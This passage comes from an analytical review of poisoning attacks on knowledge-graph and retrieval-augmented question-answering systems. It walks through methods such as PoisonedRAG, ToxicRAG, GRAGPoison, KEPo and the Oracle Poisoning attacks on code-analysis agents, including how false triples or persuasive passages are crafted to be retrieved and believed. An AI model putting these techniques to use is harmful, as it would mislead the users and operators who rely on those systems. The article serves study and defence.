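The prompt also made the model more likely to accept the false facts, because it instructed the model to treat the retrieved facts as its only source of truth and to reply "I do not know" if they were insufficient. The model still sometimes ignored a planted fact, apparently because it had already learned the right answer or because the planted fact gave a film a second release year.

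### Why every search found a false fact

In all the tests, 100% of searches returned at least one false item. AURA's test system finds the entity in the question and fetches every fact connected to it, true or false, with no limit on the number. RoG would discard a false director when the question was about genre, because the relation doesn't match its plan, but AURA's system fetches the director anyway.

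The vertex cover makes such an attachment likely, because every link has a chosen node on at least one end, but it doesn't guarantee one. Suppose *Titanic* is a chosen node and the only item planted for it is a copy of itself. The copy is linked to James Cameron and the other neighbours of *Titanic*, but not to *Titanic*. A search of the links of *Titanic* would then find nothing false unless one of its neighbours had also been copied. A perfect rate therefore also needs many false facts.

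Results were similar whether the system located the entity by name, by similarity of meaning or by both. Two widely used packages, Microsoft's GraphRAG and LlamaIndex, also retrieved false items every time, and 91.9% to 96.6% of their correct answers became wrong. None of these tests used a retriever that scores single triples, as SubgraphRAG does, or follows planned relation paths, as RoG does, so the 100% retrieval rate may not apply to those systems.

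### How much the graph grew

AURA added 252,145 false triples to MetaQA's clean graph of 134,741. This almost tripled the graph to 386,886 triples, 65% of them false. *Making Theft Useless* describes the number of false facts as small, which these counts contradict.

The paper also tested one to four planted items per chosen node and found that a single item already spoiled over 94% of the correct answers, while more items added little. The number of items can understate how much the graph changes, because a copied node counts as one item however many links it has. On the WebQSP graph, adding one false link for each of the 19,924 chosen nodes would increase the 5.8 million triples by 0.3%. Adding one copied node for each would at least double the graph, because every link touches a chosen node and would be copied at least once.

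Even copying nodes doesn't easily explain the MetaQA total. Each link has two ends, so copying each chosen node once can add at most two false triples for every true one, or 269,482 in all. The reported number is 94% of that maximum. To produce that many with one copy per node, both ends of 87% of the links would have to be chosen nodes, although a minimum cover requires only one end of each link. AURA's designers probably planted several items per node in this test.

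One item per node can also mean several false triples per question, because a film's neighbours may be chosen nodes too, and each can bring its own false facts into the search. This is presumably how *Addicted* came to have 18. AURA is therefore not evidence that a single false triple is enough to corrupt an answer. Its owner could also write freely to the whole graph and wanted any wrong answer, whereas an outside attacker who tried to add two false facts for every true one would have trouble going unnoticed.

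### Detecting and cleaning the false facts

A thief might try to remove the false facts before using the graph. AURA's designers ran four such attempts on MetaQA.

| Method | What it looks for | Share of false triples found |
|---|---|---|
| ODDBALL | Nodes with unusual patterns of links | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec check | Triples that don't fit their surroundings | 3.3% |
| SEKA | Unusual structure and meaning together | 5.5% |
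| TransE trained on the clean graph | Triples that the model scores as implausible | 19.8% |

ODDBALL and the Node2Vec check together caught 5.5%. Using both kinds of falsehood helped AURA avoid detection. The structural detector caught 20.7% when AURA used only extra nodes from the language model, and the check on meaning caught 28.7% when AURA used only false links from link prediction.

These low rates may be largely due to the size of the budget. The first three methods search for anomalies, but false triples outnumbered true ones in this graph by almost two to one, and a pattern shared by most of the graph is not an anomaly. The test doesn't show whether twenty false triples among 4,228 true ones would be easier or harder to find. It also omits how many true facts each method flagged by mistake, and without that number it is hard to judge from a detection rate whether a method is usable.

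TransE represents entities and relations as vectors, placed so that head plus relation lands close to tail for true triples. Its score for a triple is

−‖h + r − t‖

and the cleaning step deletes triples that score below a threshold. The designers trained it on the original graph, which a real thief would not have. Even so, 80.2% of the false triples survived. The share of correct answers that went wrong fell from 94.7% to 82.3%, so removing a fifth of the false triples rescued about an eighth of the lost answers.

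The test favoured the thief by providing a model of the clean graph, but it also favoured the false links, because AURA picks links that a link prediction model rates as plausible, and TransE is a model of that type. TransE has vectors only for entities in its training data, so the thief could have identified the extra nodes by their missing vectors and deleted them. The paper doesn't explain how the test scored these nodes. A different threshold would also have changed the result, though the thief would have lost some true facts.

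## Whether models trust graph facts more than text

The prompt in the AURA tests told the model to treat the retrieved facts as its only source of truth. A model that repeats a false triple under that instruction may only be following the prompt, so a high adoption rate doesn't show that models trust graph facts more than text. Some papers on graph poisoning assume that models do trust graph facts more. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, for example, argue that AI agents treat graph query results as ground truth.

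The assumption that models trust graph facts more than text can mean three different things. A model might give more weight to a triple than to a sentence that makes the same claim. It might give more weight to a tool's output than to the same words pasted into the prompt. Or it might give more weight to retrieved facts, in any form, than to what it learned in training. Each of these needs a different controlled test.

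| Comparison | What the test should vary | What it should keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Triple or sentence | The notation | The claim, the amount of detail, the position in the prompt and the means of delivery |
| Tool output or pasted text | Whether the words arrive from a tool or in the user's message | The exact words and the rest of the prompt |
| Retrieved fact or model memory | Whether the retrieved fact agrees with the answer the model gives unaided | The question, the format and the number of retrieved facts |

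All three tests also have to distinguish whether a model believes a fact or is just reporting it. The two alternative instructions in *RAG-Stress* (2026) are a useful control for this. The strict one makes the documents the primary source of truth and asks for an answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one tells the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts. A model that repeats a well-known falsehood only under the strict instruction is probably just reporting it.

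### The same facts as triples and as prose

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly testing triples against prose in *Format as a Prior*. They took 4,000 factual claims from a public collection, each with three counterclaims, making 12,000 contradictory pairs. Every claim came with a supporting passage, and GPT-4o-mini converted some of the passages into triples, tables or infoboxes (the boxes of key facts on Wikipedia pages).

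A model then received evidence for both claims in a pair, in two different formats and in random order, and answered a question about them. In one pair, the same politician was a provincial deputy in Barcelona in one claim and a member of the European Parliament in the other. To keep the models' memory from affecting the comparison, Liu and colleagues first asked each model every question 16 times without evidence and kept only the questions for which it never answered with the factual claim.

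Their main measure leaves out answers that mention both claims:

(answers that follow the triples) / (answers that follow the triples + answers that follow the text)

A score of 50% means no preference. When there was no limit on how many triples the converter could extract, the average over the ten models was about 51%, with five models favouring the triples and five the text. When the triples and the text contained the same facts, the average fell to 33.6%, and all ten models favoured the text, with scores from about 27% to 39%.

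The number of triples explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues also compared texts with evidence containing 4, 8 or 12 triples. The averages below come from their published counts.

| Triples in the evidence | One-sided answers that followed the triples |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 41% |
| 12 | 47% |

So triples had no advantage as a format, and they became more convincing as they supplied more detail. The original passages had an advantage because some were written to persuade. One includes quotes from politicians and ends with the statement that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports" its claim. Conversion to triples removes most of that language. Liu and colleagues describe the matched texts as having identical factual entries, but the texts could still have presented those facts more forcefully.

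They also conclude that models treat tidy structure as a sign of reliability, but their counts don't support this for triples. They randomly replaced brackets, commas and similar marks, with a probability of up to 90%. When choosing between intact and badly damaged triples, eight of the ten models picked the damaged ones slightly more often, which is further evidence that the triple notation itself has little effect on which facts models trust. Models did prefer intact infoboxes to damaged ones.

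The models tested were GPT-4o-mini and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all now old. No published experiment appears to have compared a triple with a sentence stating the same fact. The evidence gives no reason to think that models trust triples more than text, but it is too narrow to rule this out for the models of late 2026.

It is also unclear why more triples help. They may add information, or the model may count repetition as independent support. The design of *GraphEcho* (2026) could separate these explanations. It begins with one piece of evidence for a claim and one against it. One version adds four more representations of the supporting evidence, and another supplies support from five distinct origins. If the verdict shifts equally in both, the model is counting copies as independent evidence, and an attacker could gain from attaching the same false claim to several paths.

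### False triples against true text

A second experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), five of whom also worked on *RAG Safety*, built the ConflictQA benchmark from WebQSP and CWQ. Each question comes with both triples and text, and one of the two can be false. The team replaced the correct answers in the triples with plausible wrong ones from GPT-4o, then had a model write Wikipedia-style passages that agreed with the false triples.

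For 802 single-hop questions, either source was enough to give the answer. The table shows exact match for six of the models.

| Model | Both sources true | False triples, true text | True triples, false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 30.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.8% | 32.7% | 49.0% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 78.2% | 29.3% | 32.2% |
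| Qwen3 8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |

False triples did more damage than false text to all nine general-purpose models. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues conclude that models lean towards concise triples when they answer directly. They also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning could shift the models towards the text, so the preference isn't fixed.

The two experiments probably reached opposite results because they compared different things. In ConflictQA, each question came with an average of 1.8 triples, while the accompanying text ran to about 390 tokens when it was true and 330 when it was false. Each triple held the relation that the question asked about, because the benchmark's questions were written for the same graph. The text was usually the opening of the answer's Wikipedia page, with the relevant fact added if it was missing. A model would find the answer sooner in the triples. Liu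 and colleagues matched the content more closely and found the opposite preference.

ConflictQA is nevertheless closer to a real system that searches both a graph and documents, where a triple is usually short and to the point and the passage beside it is longer and also covers other things. True text in the prompt is therefore weak protection against a false triple. In the false-triple test, GPT-5.1 had a correct passage for every question and still lost 55 points.

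The scores also suggest that the models made little use of their own knowledge to choose between the sources. If a model followed the triples on a fixed share of questions, whether or not they were true, its scores in the two conflict tests would add up to its score with both sources true. Using its own knowledge to pick the true source would raise the sum. For GPT-5.1, the sum is 83.9%, slightly less than the 87.3% it scored with both sources true, and the sum also falls short for six of the other eight models. Exact match gives no credit to an answer that lists both candidates, which lowers the sums, so some models may have noticed more conflicts than this calculation implies.

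### Six attacks on a software graph

*Oracle Poisoning*, by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, is the work most often relevant to claims about trust in graphs, but it tests something different. Programmers' AI agents query the 42-million-node software graph through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. The table lists the paper's six attacks and what the agents concluded. The last column gives the share of trials in which models accepted the false claim when asked directly.

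| Attack | Change to the graph | False conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake package | 3 nodes created | Version 99.0.1 of a library is the latest | 270 of 270 trials, nine models |
| Hidden dependency | 3 nodes created | A malicious library is a normal part of a program | Demonstration only |
| Fake safety check | 3 nodes created | The program guards against SQL injection | 269 of 269 valid trials, nine models |
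| Diverted monitoring | 4 nodes created | The company is collecting its security events | Demonstration only |
| Bad examples | 6 nodes created | Insecure code is the established pattern | 0% to 20%, three models |
| Falsified properties | 1 node modified | Someone has fixed an SQL injection flaw | 100%, three models |

The paper puts the smallest budget at one or two changes to nodes or links per objective. This matches the attacks that falsified properties, but the other five attacks each created three to six nodes and the links between them. The 19 new nodes still made up only 0.000045% of the graph.

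The main test used the fake safety check. SQL injection is an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command, and programs prevent it by checking the input first. The attackers created three linked functions, which in order receive a user's request, check the input and run the database query. Before the attack, an agent looked for the first function, found nothing, and replied that it could not confirm that the input was checked. After the attack, it followed the links and reported that the risk appeared to be mitigated.

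Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues then ran the test 30 times on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers added caveats, and raters first classed these as mixed. If those six don't count as acceptances, Sonnet 4.6's acceptance rate is 80% and the other eight models remain at 100%.

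The 30 trials repeated one question about one invented function, so the paper's 95% confidence interval of 88% to 100% for each model covers variation between runs of that question, not how often the model would accept other false claims. The result did hold for at least one other plausible claim, in the fake-package test.

The result depended heavily on how well the attacker disguised the data. The team tested four levels of sophistication on three models, which received the data through a tool.

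| Level | What the attacker does | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Uses suspicious names, such as "hack_sanitize_v2" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Basic | Uses reasonable names but leaves errors, such as a wrong file extension | 31.6% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Competent | Follows naming conventions and cites OWASP, a well-known source of security guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
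| Expert | Adds references to code reviews, penetration tests and audits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The main tests used the competent level. These models rejected every naive attempt, so they did not accept everything the graph returned. They accepted or rejected data based on how plausible it looked, which doesn't stop an attacker who can read the graph and copy its conventions.

### What the agents had to go on

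The agents in the main test had no evidence against the false claim. The tool returned the same three fake functions whatever query the model wrote. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues repeated the test with a live database, the agents accepted the claim at almost the same rate, but that database held nothing to contradict it either. The question was about a function that existed only in the planted data. The agents could not check the claim from memory because the program was private. A careful human reviewer with the same search result might have reached the same conclusion, but the team did not test any people.

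The 100% acceptance rate in the software tests shows that models accept a plausible record when nothing contradicts it, but not how often they would prefer a false fact to a competing true one. Models face that choice with RoG, which usually retrieves the true path along with the false one. When the team gave three models a second tool that searched the source code and failed to find the fake function, the share of answers that simply accepted the claim fell to between 0% and 25%.

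Missing support seems to be weaker evidence than a contradiction. In a follow-up, an agent could also search records of the programmers' tasks, which didn't mention the input check. The agent kept its conclusion, explaining that programmers don't record every change there. This is true of many software teams, so the explanation was reasonable, but it happened to protect the attacker.

How often models accept a claim in the graph depends partly on how the question is worded. The main prompt asked whether the function guarded against SQL injection, told the model to check the graph, and required a yes or no with a brief justification. A model that answers "yes" to this prompt may only be reporting what the graph contains. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues instead used an open-ended request to analyse the function's security, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5 mini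 and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those lower rates don't prove disbelief, because an open-ended analysis lets a model list risks and recommendations without giving a verdict. The team found that the models mostly hedged. Acceptance rates for the same data ranged from 3% to 100% across the two prompts, so neither prompt's rate is a good measure of belief. Operators should test with the questions their users ask. The higher rates are the relevant ones for applications that turn the model's output into a yes or no, such as "approve this code".

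### Tool output and pasted text

In *Oracle Poisoning*, GPT-5.1 accepted the fake safety check in all 30 trials when the data came through a tool, but in none of 30 when the data appeared as text in the prompt. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that tests with pasted text can make a model look safer than it is.

The table combines the results for seven of the eight models tested both ways. The eighth, GPT-4o, accepted the claim every time by either route. In some early tests, the fake functions' names began with the label "SecurityTest_V2_" to make them easy to delete afterwards, and those results have their own column. Where two figures appear, they come from separate runs of 30 and 20 trials.

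| Model | Pasted, with test label | Pasted, realistic names | Tool, realistic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3%, 40% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13%, 0% | 0% | 100% |

Four models accepted the claim far more often through a tool, and none accepted it less often. This is decent evidence that the agent-and-tool setup as a whole makes some models easier to mislead, but weaker evidence that the tool channel itself is the cause, because the prompts differed in other ways. The pasted version called the model a security reviewer and gave it a one-line chain of functions. The tool version called it a security analysis agent and returned structured data with annotations about OWASP compliance.

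GPT-5.1 accepted the pasted claim every time when the function names began with "SecurityTest_V2_", a label that ought to raise suspicion, and never when the names looked real. This change in naming had as large an effect as the tool did, so the difference in wording between the pasted and tool prompts might have an equally large effect.

A better-controlled experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently varied whether the data came in a user or tool message, whether it was plain text or structured JSON, whether it included a description of its structure, and whether the system prompt described an agent. Each of the 16 combinations had ten trials.

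| Delivery | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 100% | 100% |
| Tool message | 75% | 100% |

Tool delivery never raised this model's acceptance rate, which was already at its maximum for user messages. When the tool returned plain text, acceptance fell, to 40% in one combination, perhaps because database tools don't usually return prose. The paper attributes 62.9% of the variation to the combination of tool and JSON and 15.7% to tool delivery alone. These two effects must be equal in a balanced experiment with these averages, so the breakdown looks like a calculation error.

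This experiment is also the only part of *Oracle Poisoning* that compares structured data with plain text, and it tested only one model. The structured data were JSON records of functions, not triples, and the model wasn't given a contrary claim to weigh against them. The paper's main results compare how the data is delivered and how the question is asked, so they can't show whether a triple is more convincing than a sentence.

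Merely describing text as a tool's output may also affect a model. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave open models of up to 14 billion parameters a series of risk readings, or a summary of them, and asked whether the next value would be high or low. The prompt also included a forecast, described as an external tool's output from the same readings. The forecast was always wrong and the readings always pointed to the right answer, yet some models relied too much on the forecast. Because the forecast was ordinary text in the prompt, the effect came from its description or content, not from a tool channel.

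Carletti and colleagues found other tendencies that an attacker might exploit. When two sources disagreed, the models responded more consistently to which was more recent than to an explicit sign that one was unreliable. Almost all the models also did better when the correct source came last in the prompt. If these tendencies extend to graph facts, a model could accept a false triple with a recent date even beside a warning about its quality, though nobody seems to have tested this.

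### Graph facts and model memory

In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested graph facts against a model's memory by asking the same question with different versions of a graph. They used 4,028 questions whose answers and supporting paths are in Wikidata. In one version of each graph, they replaced the correct answer with another entity. For example, when the question asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, the altered graph gives the French franc instead of the euro. The model chose among four options: the true answer, the planted one, a third entity and "insufficient information".

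The model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) chose the graph's answer 60.9% of the time with the intact graph, and the planted answer 42.4% of the time with the altered one. The options and their order were identical, so the 18.5-point gap roughly measures how much less often the model accepts a false answer from the graph than a true one. The model's memory of facts from training probably accounts for much of the gap. Pham and colleagues don't report how the remaining answers divided among the other options, so some of the gap could be due to refusals.

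GRACE counts the planted answer as correct because it scores models on whether they follow the evidence they are given. This is sensible when the graph holds newer facts than the model does. For an operator worried about poisoning, however, a higher score indicates that the model is more vulnerable to planted facts.

Pham and colleagues tried a small classifier that predicted from the question whether the model could answer unaided, and skipped retrieval if so. One version skipped 68% of the searches. It reduced how often the model chose the planted answer from 42.4% to 32.7%, and lowered accuracy on intact graphs by only 1.4 points. They list the drop in planted answers as a loss, but it is a gain when the graph is poisoned. However, the same classifier would also make a system miss real changes to facts.

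They also trained a component that points the model to the facts in the graph most relevant to the question. It raised accuracy on intact graphs from 62.8% to 69.0%, but the model also chose the planted answer more often, by 7.6 points. The component made the model easier to mislead because it rated facts by relevance and had no way to check whether they were true.

A clean test of memory requires first establishing which answers the model knew, and GRACE doesn't do this. Yigit-Sert first checked what the model knew, then tested it with text passages, including mixes of true and false ones. GPT-4o's error rate on the 74 questions it had known rose from 38% with no false passages to 42% with one, 46% with two and 57% with three. False claims did much more harm once nothing in the prompt contradicted them, with the first false passage adding three errors and the third adding eight.

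Yigit-Sert also rated how assertive the wrong answers were, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with genuine ones. The wrong answers given with false passages must therefore have averaged at least 1.6, so at least 60% of them got the top rating. Users can't rely on the model's tone to spot wrong answers. A single author assigned the ratings, and no equivalent measurement exists for triples.

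General knowledge can protect a model even when it knows nothing about the particular graph. The attack with bad examples in *Oracle Poisoning* presented insecure code, such as a program that doesn't check a website's security certificate, as the established pattern. Models accepted it in at most 20% of trials, because they could recognise the code as dangerous without relying on the graph. General knowledge doesn't help a model detect a false statement that a private program calls a certain function.

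A system can also appear to resist false facts because it barely uses its graph. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) altered every link in the graphs used by earlier commonsense question-answering models. On one benchmark, accuracy was 53.4% both after swapping relations between links and after replacing them with different relations, although replacement left the graph much less like the original. The method that preserved the most accuracy also changed the graph the most. Testers should therefore remove or scramble the true triples before testing a system with false ones. If the answers hardly change, a low rate of adopting false triples doesn't show whether the model can tell them from true ones.

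## How poisoned triples compare with poisoned text

Many question-answering systems search ordinary documents instead of a knowledge graph, and researchers attacked those systems first. In passage poisoning, the attacker adds misleading text to the documents. In a passage, unlike in a triple, the attacker can repeat the user's question, give reasons and explain why the true answer no longer holds. The two kinds of attack overlap in systems that build a graph from documents.

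### Getting a passage retrieved and believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a poisoned passage. The retriever must select it for the target question, and the model must give the target answer after reading it. They build each passage P from two parts, one for each condition:

P = S + I

The second part, I, is a false story of about 30 words. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the target answer "Tim Cook", GPT-4 wrote that Cook had joined OpenAI in a surprise change of leadership in 2024. The attacker then gives a language model only this story and asks it the question. If the model doesn't give the target answer, GPT-4 writes a new story. Getting a story that worked took between one and three attempts on average.

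The first part, S, is meant to get the poisoned text retrieved. The retriever selects passages close in meaning to the question, so an attacker who knows nothing else about the retriever copies the question itself into S, since no other text is closer in meaning. An attacker who has the retriever's internal parameters can search for wording that scores even higher.

For each of 100 questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, Zou and colleagues planted five passages in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The target answer appeared in 97% of the outputs from Google's PaLM 2, and in 99% and 91% on two other benchmarks, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Any output containing the target answer counted, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. The team also checked outputs by hand and got similar rates, such as 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4.

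Passages that met only one condition mostly did worse. When the passage was just a copy of the question, the retriever always returned it, but the attack succeeded on 3% of the Natural Questions targets. The false story without the question succeeded on 69%, and the retriever returned about half of the planted stories. On HotpotQA, the story alone succeeded every time, so copying the question isn't always necessary.

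The system gave the model five passages per question, the same number the attacker had planted. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages that reached the model were false, so it rarely had any true evidence to weigh against them. RoG, by contrast, usually passed on the true path along with the false ones. The attacker supplied nearly all of the evidence behind the 97% result, so it isn't comparable with the results for false triples.

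### One passage per question

Later attacks use a single poisoned passage, which takes less access and is harder to notice. The model may then also receive four genuine passages, so the false one has to lead it to the target answer despite them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced one such attack, CorruptRAG. According to *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the basic version of CorruptRAG also splits the passage in two and puts the question in the first part. The second part presents the correct answer as outdated and the target answer as current. In another version, a language model rewrites the passage so that it looks less like a template.

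AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), first writes a passage that covers every part of the question, then adds a self-contained chain of evidence for the target answer, and finally adds signs of authority from the relevant field.

Lu, Li and colleagues combined these ideas in *ToxicRAG* (September 2026). Their passage openly presents the target answer as new, describes invented events that overturned the old answer, and names up to 15 institutions that supposedly agree. In one example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. According to the passage, early cast lists credited Greg Wise (the correct answer), newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error, and several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

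The team retested the earlier attacks with one passage per question. The table gives the success rates with Llama 3 8B as the answering model. An attack counted as successful if a second model judged that the system gave the target answer after the attack but not before it.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 32% | 27% | 37% |
| CorruptRAG, basic | 47% | 43% | 28% |
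| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73% | 63% | 58% |
| AuthChain | 83% | 69% | 53% |
| ToxicRAG | 88% | 80% | 62% |

Across the four answering models, ToxicRAG's rates ranged from 61% to 91%. Retrieval rank doesn't explain its lead, because on Natural Questions a poisoned passage ranked first for 47% of the questions under ToxicRAG, compared with 90% under PoisonedRAG. These figures include passages planted for other questions. Once a passage was retrieved, its wording seems to have mattered more than its position. Length may also have helped, since ToxicRAG's passages could run to 220 words and the team didn't hold length constant.

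The ranking of the best attacks is less certain than it appears in the table, partly because Lu and colleagues drew a separate sample of questions for each attack. When they reran ToxicRAG with what appear to be the same settings, its rates were 71%, 70% and 56%, which are 6 to 17 points lower than in the table. ToxicRAG leads the runner-up in the table by only 4 to 11 points. The gap between PoisonedRAG and the attacks that include arguments against the true answer is too large to be explained by this variation.

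The collections were also tiny. For Natural Questions, the index held between 115 and 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, along with 100 poisoned ones. Most questions can have had only one relevant genuine passage to contradict the false story. A larger collection with several good sources on each topic would be a harder test for the attack.

### Triples and passages side by side

| | False triple inserted into a graph | Poisoned passage |
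|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to write to the graph | A page or document that the system will collect |
| Retrieval | Must fit the search, often with an exact relation label | Must resemble the question, which the attacker can copy |
| Room for persuasion | Two entities and a relation | Dates, reasons and invented sources |
| Reuse across questions | Can affect any question whose reasoning path uses the link | Usually written for one question |
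| Visibility to reviewers | Same format as true facts, but may clash with a type rule or an existing value | Copied questions stand out, and a long story makes more claims to check |

Attackers can usually insert poisoned text more easily than poisoned triples. They can edit a Wikipedia article, publish a website or post fake news. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But Wikidata is about as open as Wikipedia, so the difference is small for systems built on it. The difference is much larger for a company that restricts write access to its graph but collects documents from the web.

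An attacker has almost no room in a triple to argue for a false claim. In the invented graph around Lake Orlo, an attacker can add (Varnia, currency, dorin) but can't use that triple to explain that Varnia stopped using the crown last year. Some graphs allow more text because they attach descriptions to their entries, and the attackers of the software graph used those descriptions to cite security guidance and audits.

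In the ConflictQA experiments, short false triples did more damage than long false passages. The experiments placed the evidence directly in the prompt, so they didn't test which kind is easier to get retrieved.

A false triple should be easier to reuse across questions than a poisoned passage. The false currency link could lead to wrong answers about Lake Orlo, Varnia's capital or any other place in Varnia, however the user words the question. A passage that contains a copied question is tailored to that question, although similar questions may retrieve it too. Nobody has measured how many questions a directly inserted triple affects, because the main experiments with triples gave each question its own piece of the graph.

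Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CamoDocs* that copying the question into a poisoned passage leaves overlaps in wording that are easy to filter. Their attack avoids this by mixing harmful chunks with harmless ones and replacing some words in the harmless chunks. *InceptionRAG* (2026) adds that putting the whole target answer in one document leaves other traces, such as unusual statistics and contradictions with the surrounding passages. A triple has no prose style to analyse, so a reviewer has to check the fact itself. Checking one triple takes little time, but large graphs contain millions.

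### When documents become a graph

Software such as Microsoft's GraphRAG splits documents into chunks, has a language model list the entities and relations in each chunk, and merges the lists into one extracted graph. It then groups closely connected entities into communities and summarizes each one. GraphRAG can answer a question with local search, which looks for individual entities and relations that resemble the question, or global search, which ranks whole communities by their summaries. LightRAG, a lighter system, searches an extracted graph and the original text chunks together.

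A false claim that survives extraction from a document may keep some of its persuasive wording, because these graphs describe entities and relations in ordinary sentences. The original passage can also reach the model as a text chunk, so one poisoned document can supply both false text and false graph facts.

The extra steps weaken attacks designed for plain text. *GraphRAG under Fire* reports these success rates for PoisonedRAG, with five passages per question:

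| Questions | Plain text search | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

The paper gives three reasons. The extraction model may leave the false claim out, and when it reads true and false text together, it tends to record the true version. The search also favours entities with many links, and an entity that appears only in a poisoned passage has few.

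### Rival relations in GRAGPoison

GRAGPoison, the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire*, targets relations that several questions share. "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the malware Stuxnet?" both depend on the technique that Stuxnet uses, which is DLL injection. If the graph gives a different technique, both answers go wrong. The attacker can't see the graph and works from the questions alone:

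1. A language model breaks each question into steps and guesses the relations it depends on.
2. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats until every question is covered.
3. For each chosen relation, the attacker writes a rival claim, for example that Stuxnet stopped using DLL injection after March 2024 and now uses process hollowing because of an update.
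4. More passages link the rival entity to invented supporting entities, so that it has enough links to rank well in the search.

The attack succeeded on 76% to 96% of the questions, depending on the subject, when GPT-4o wrote the passages. Each poisoned relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average. The paper's introduction reports a 68% reduction in planted text, but the paper's counts don't support that figure. GRAGPoison used 16% to 32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG when GPT-4o wrote it, and at most 58% less when a small Llama model did. The reduction also depends on the target questions sharing relations, and the test questions were built to share them.

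Much of GRAGPoison's success depended on the false story in its poisoned text. Removing the claim that the change happened recently lowered the success rate by an average of 18 points. Removing the explanation for the change lowered it by 12 points, and removing the statement that the old fact no longer holds lowered it by 7. A directly inserted triple can't include any of these, which is one reason not to apply GRAGPoison's success rates to triples.

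These rates count any wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the system would have made anyway. In a second version that promoted a chosen answer, GRAGPoison succeeded on 74% to 95% of questions. PoisonedRAG's rates are identical to one decimal place under both definitions of success, on all four sets of questions. That would require every wrong answer to be the one the attacker chose, so one set of figures may have been copied from the other.

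### False updates in KEPo

KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) relies even more on the idea that facts change. The attacker first asks the system the question and notes its normal answer. A language model then dates the fact behind that answer, invents a later event that leads to the target answer, and writes a history connecting the two, with earlier background and supposedly authoritative sources. The true fact appears in the middle of this history, which helps the extraction software attach the false fact to the genuine part of the graph.

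*KEPo* justifies the method with a measure called conditional perplexity, which is high when new text Y is surprising given existing text X:

p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A history that starts from the true fact makes the false ending less surprising than a bare contradiction would be. But part of the drop in perplexity comes from the formula, which averages over tokens. Suppose a ten-token false claim has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which gives a perplexity of 100. If the attacker adds a ten-token history that also has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ but makes the claim certain, the perplexity of the whole text falls to 10 because the same probability is spread over twice as many tokens.

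Tests that removed parts of the history are better evidence. On questions about stories, removing the invented histories before and after the true fact cut KEPo's success rate against LightRAG with local search from 63.3% to 36.6%. The paper also compares KEPo with earlier attacks, using GPT-4o to judge whether each output supported the target answer. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

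| Attack | Plain text search | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | LightRAG, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 40.1% | 10.7% | 33.1% | 27.2% |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9% | 54.1% | 18.7% | 57.8% | 42.3% |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5% | 53.8% | 10.7% | 49.1% | 36.9% |
| KEPo, single target | 79.8% | 72.2% | 31.7% | 65.3% | 50.3% |

Global search was the hardest to mislead, since a few planted passages barely affect the summary of a whole community. CorruptRAG did at least as well as GRAGPoison on both graph systems, although it was designed for plain text. A version of KEPo that links the false stories for several questions raised the averages by another one or two points.

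### Changing a few words

GRAGPoison and KEPo add text to the collection. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, instead edit text already in it, as someone might do on Wikipedia.

Their targeted attack looks for the place where a small edit will affect the answer most. It scores each community that contains the entity behind the question:

(1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

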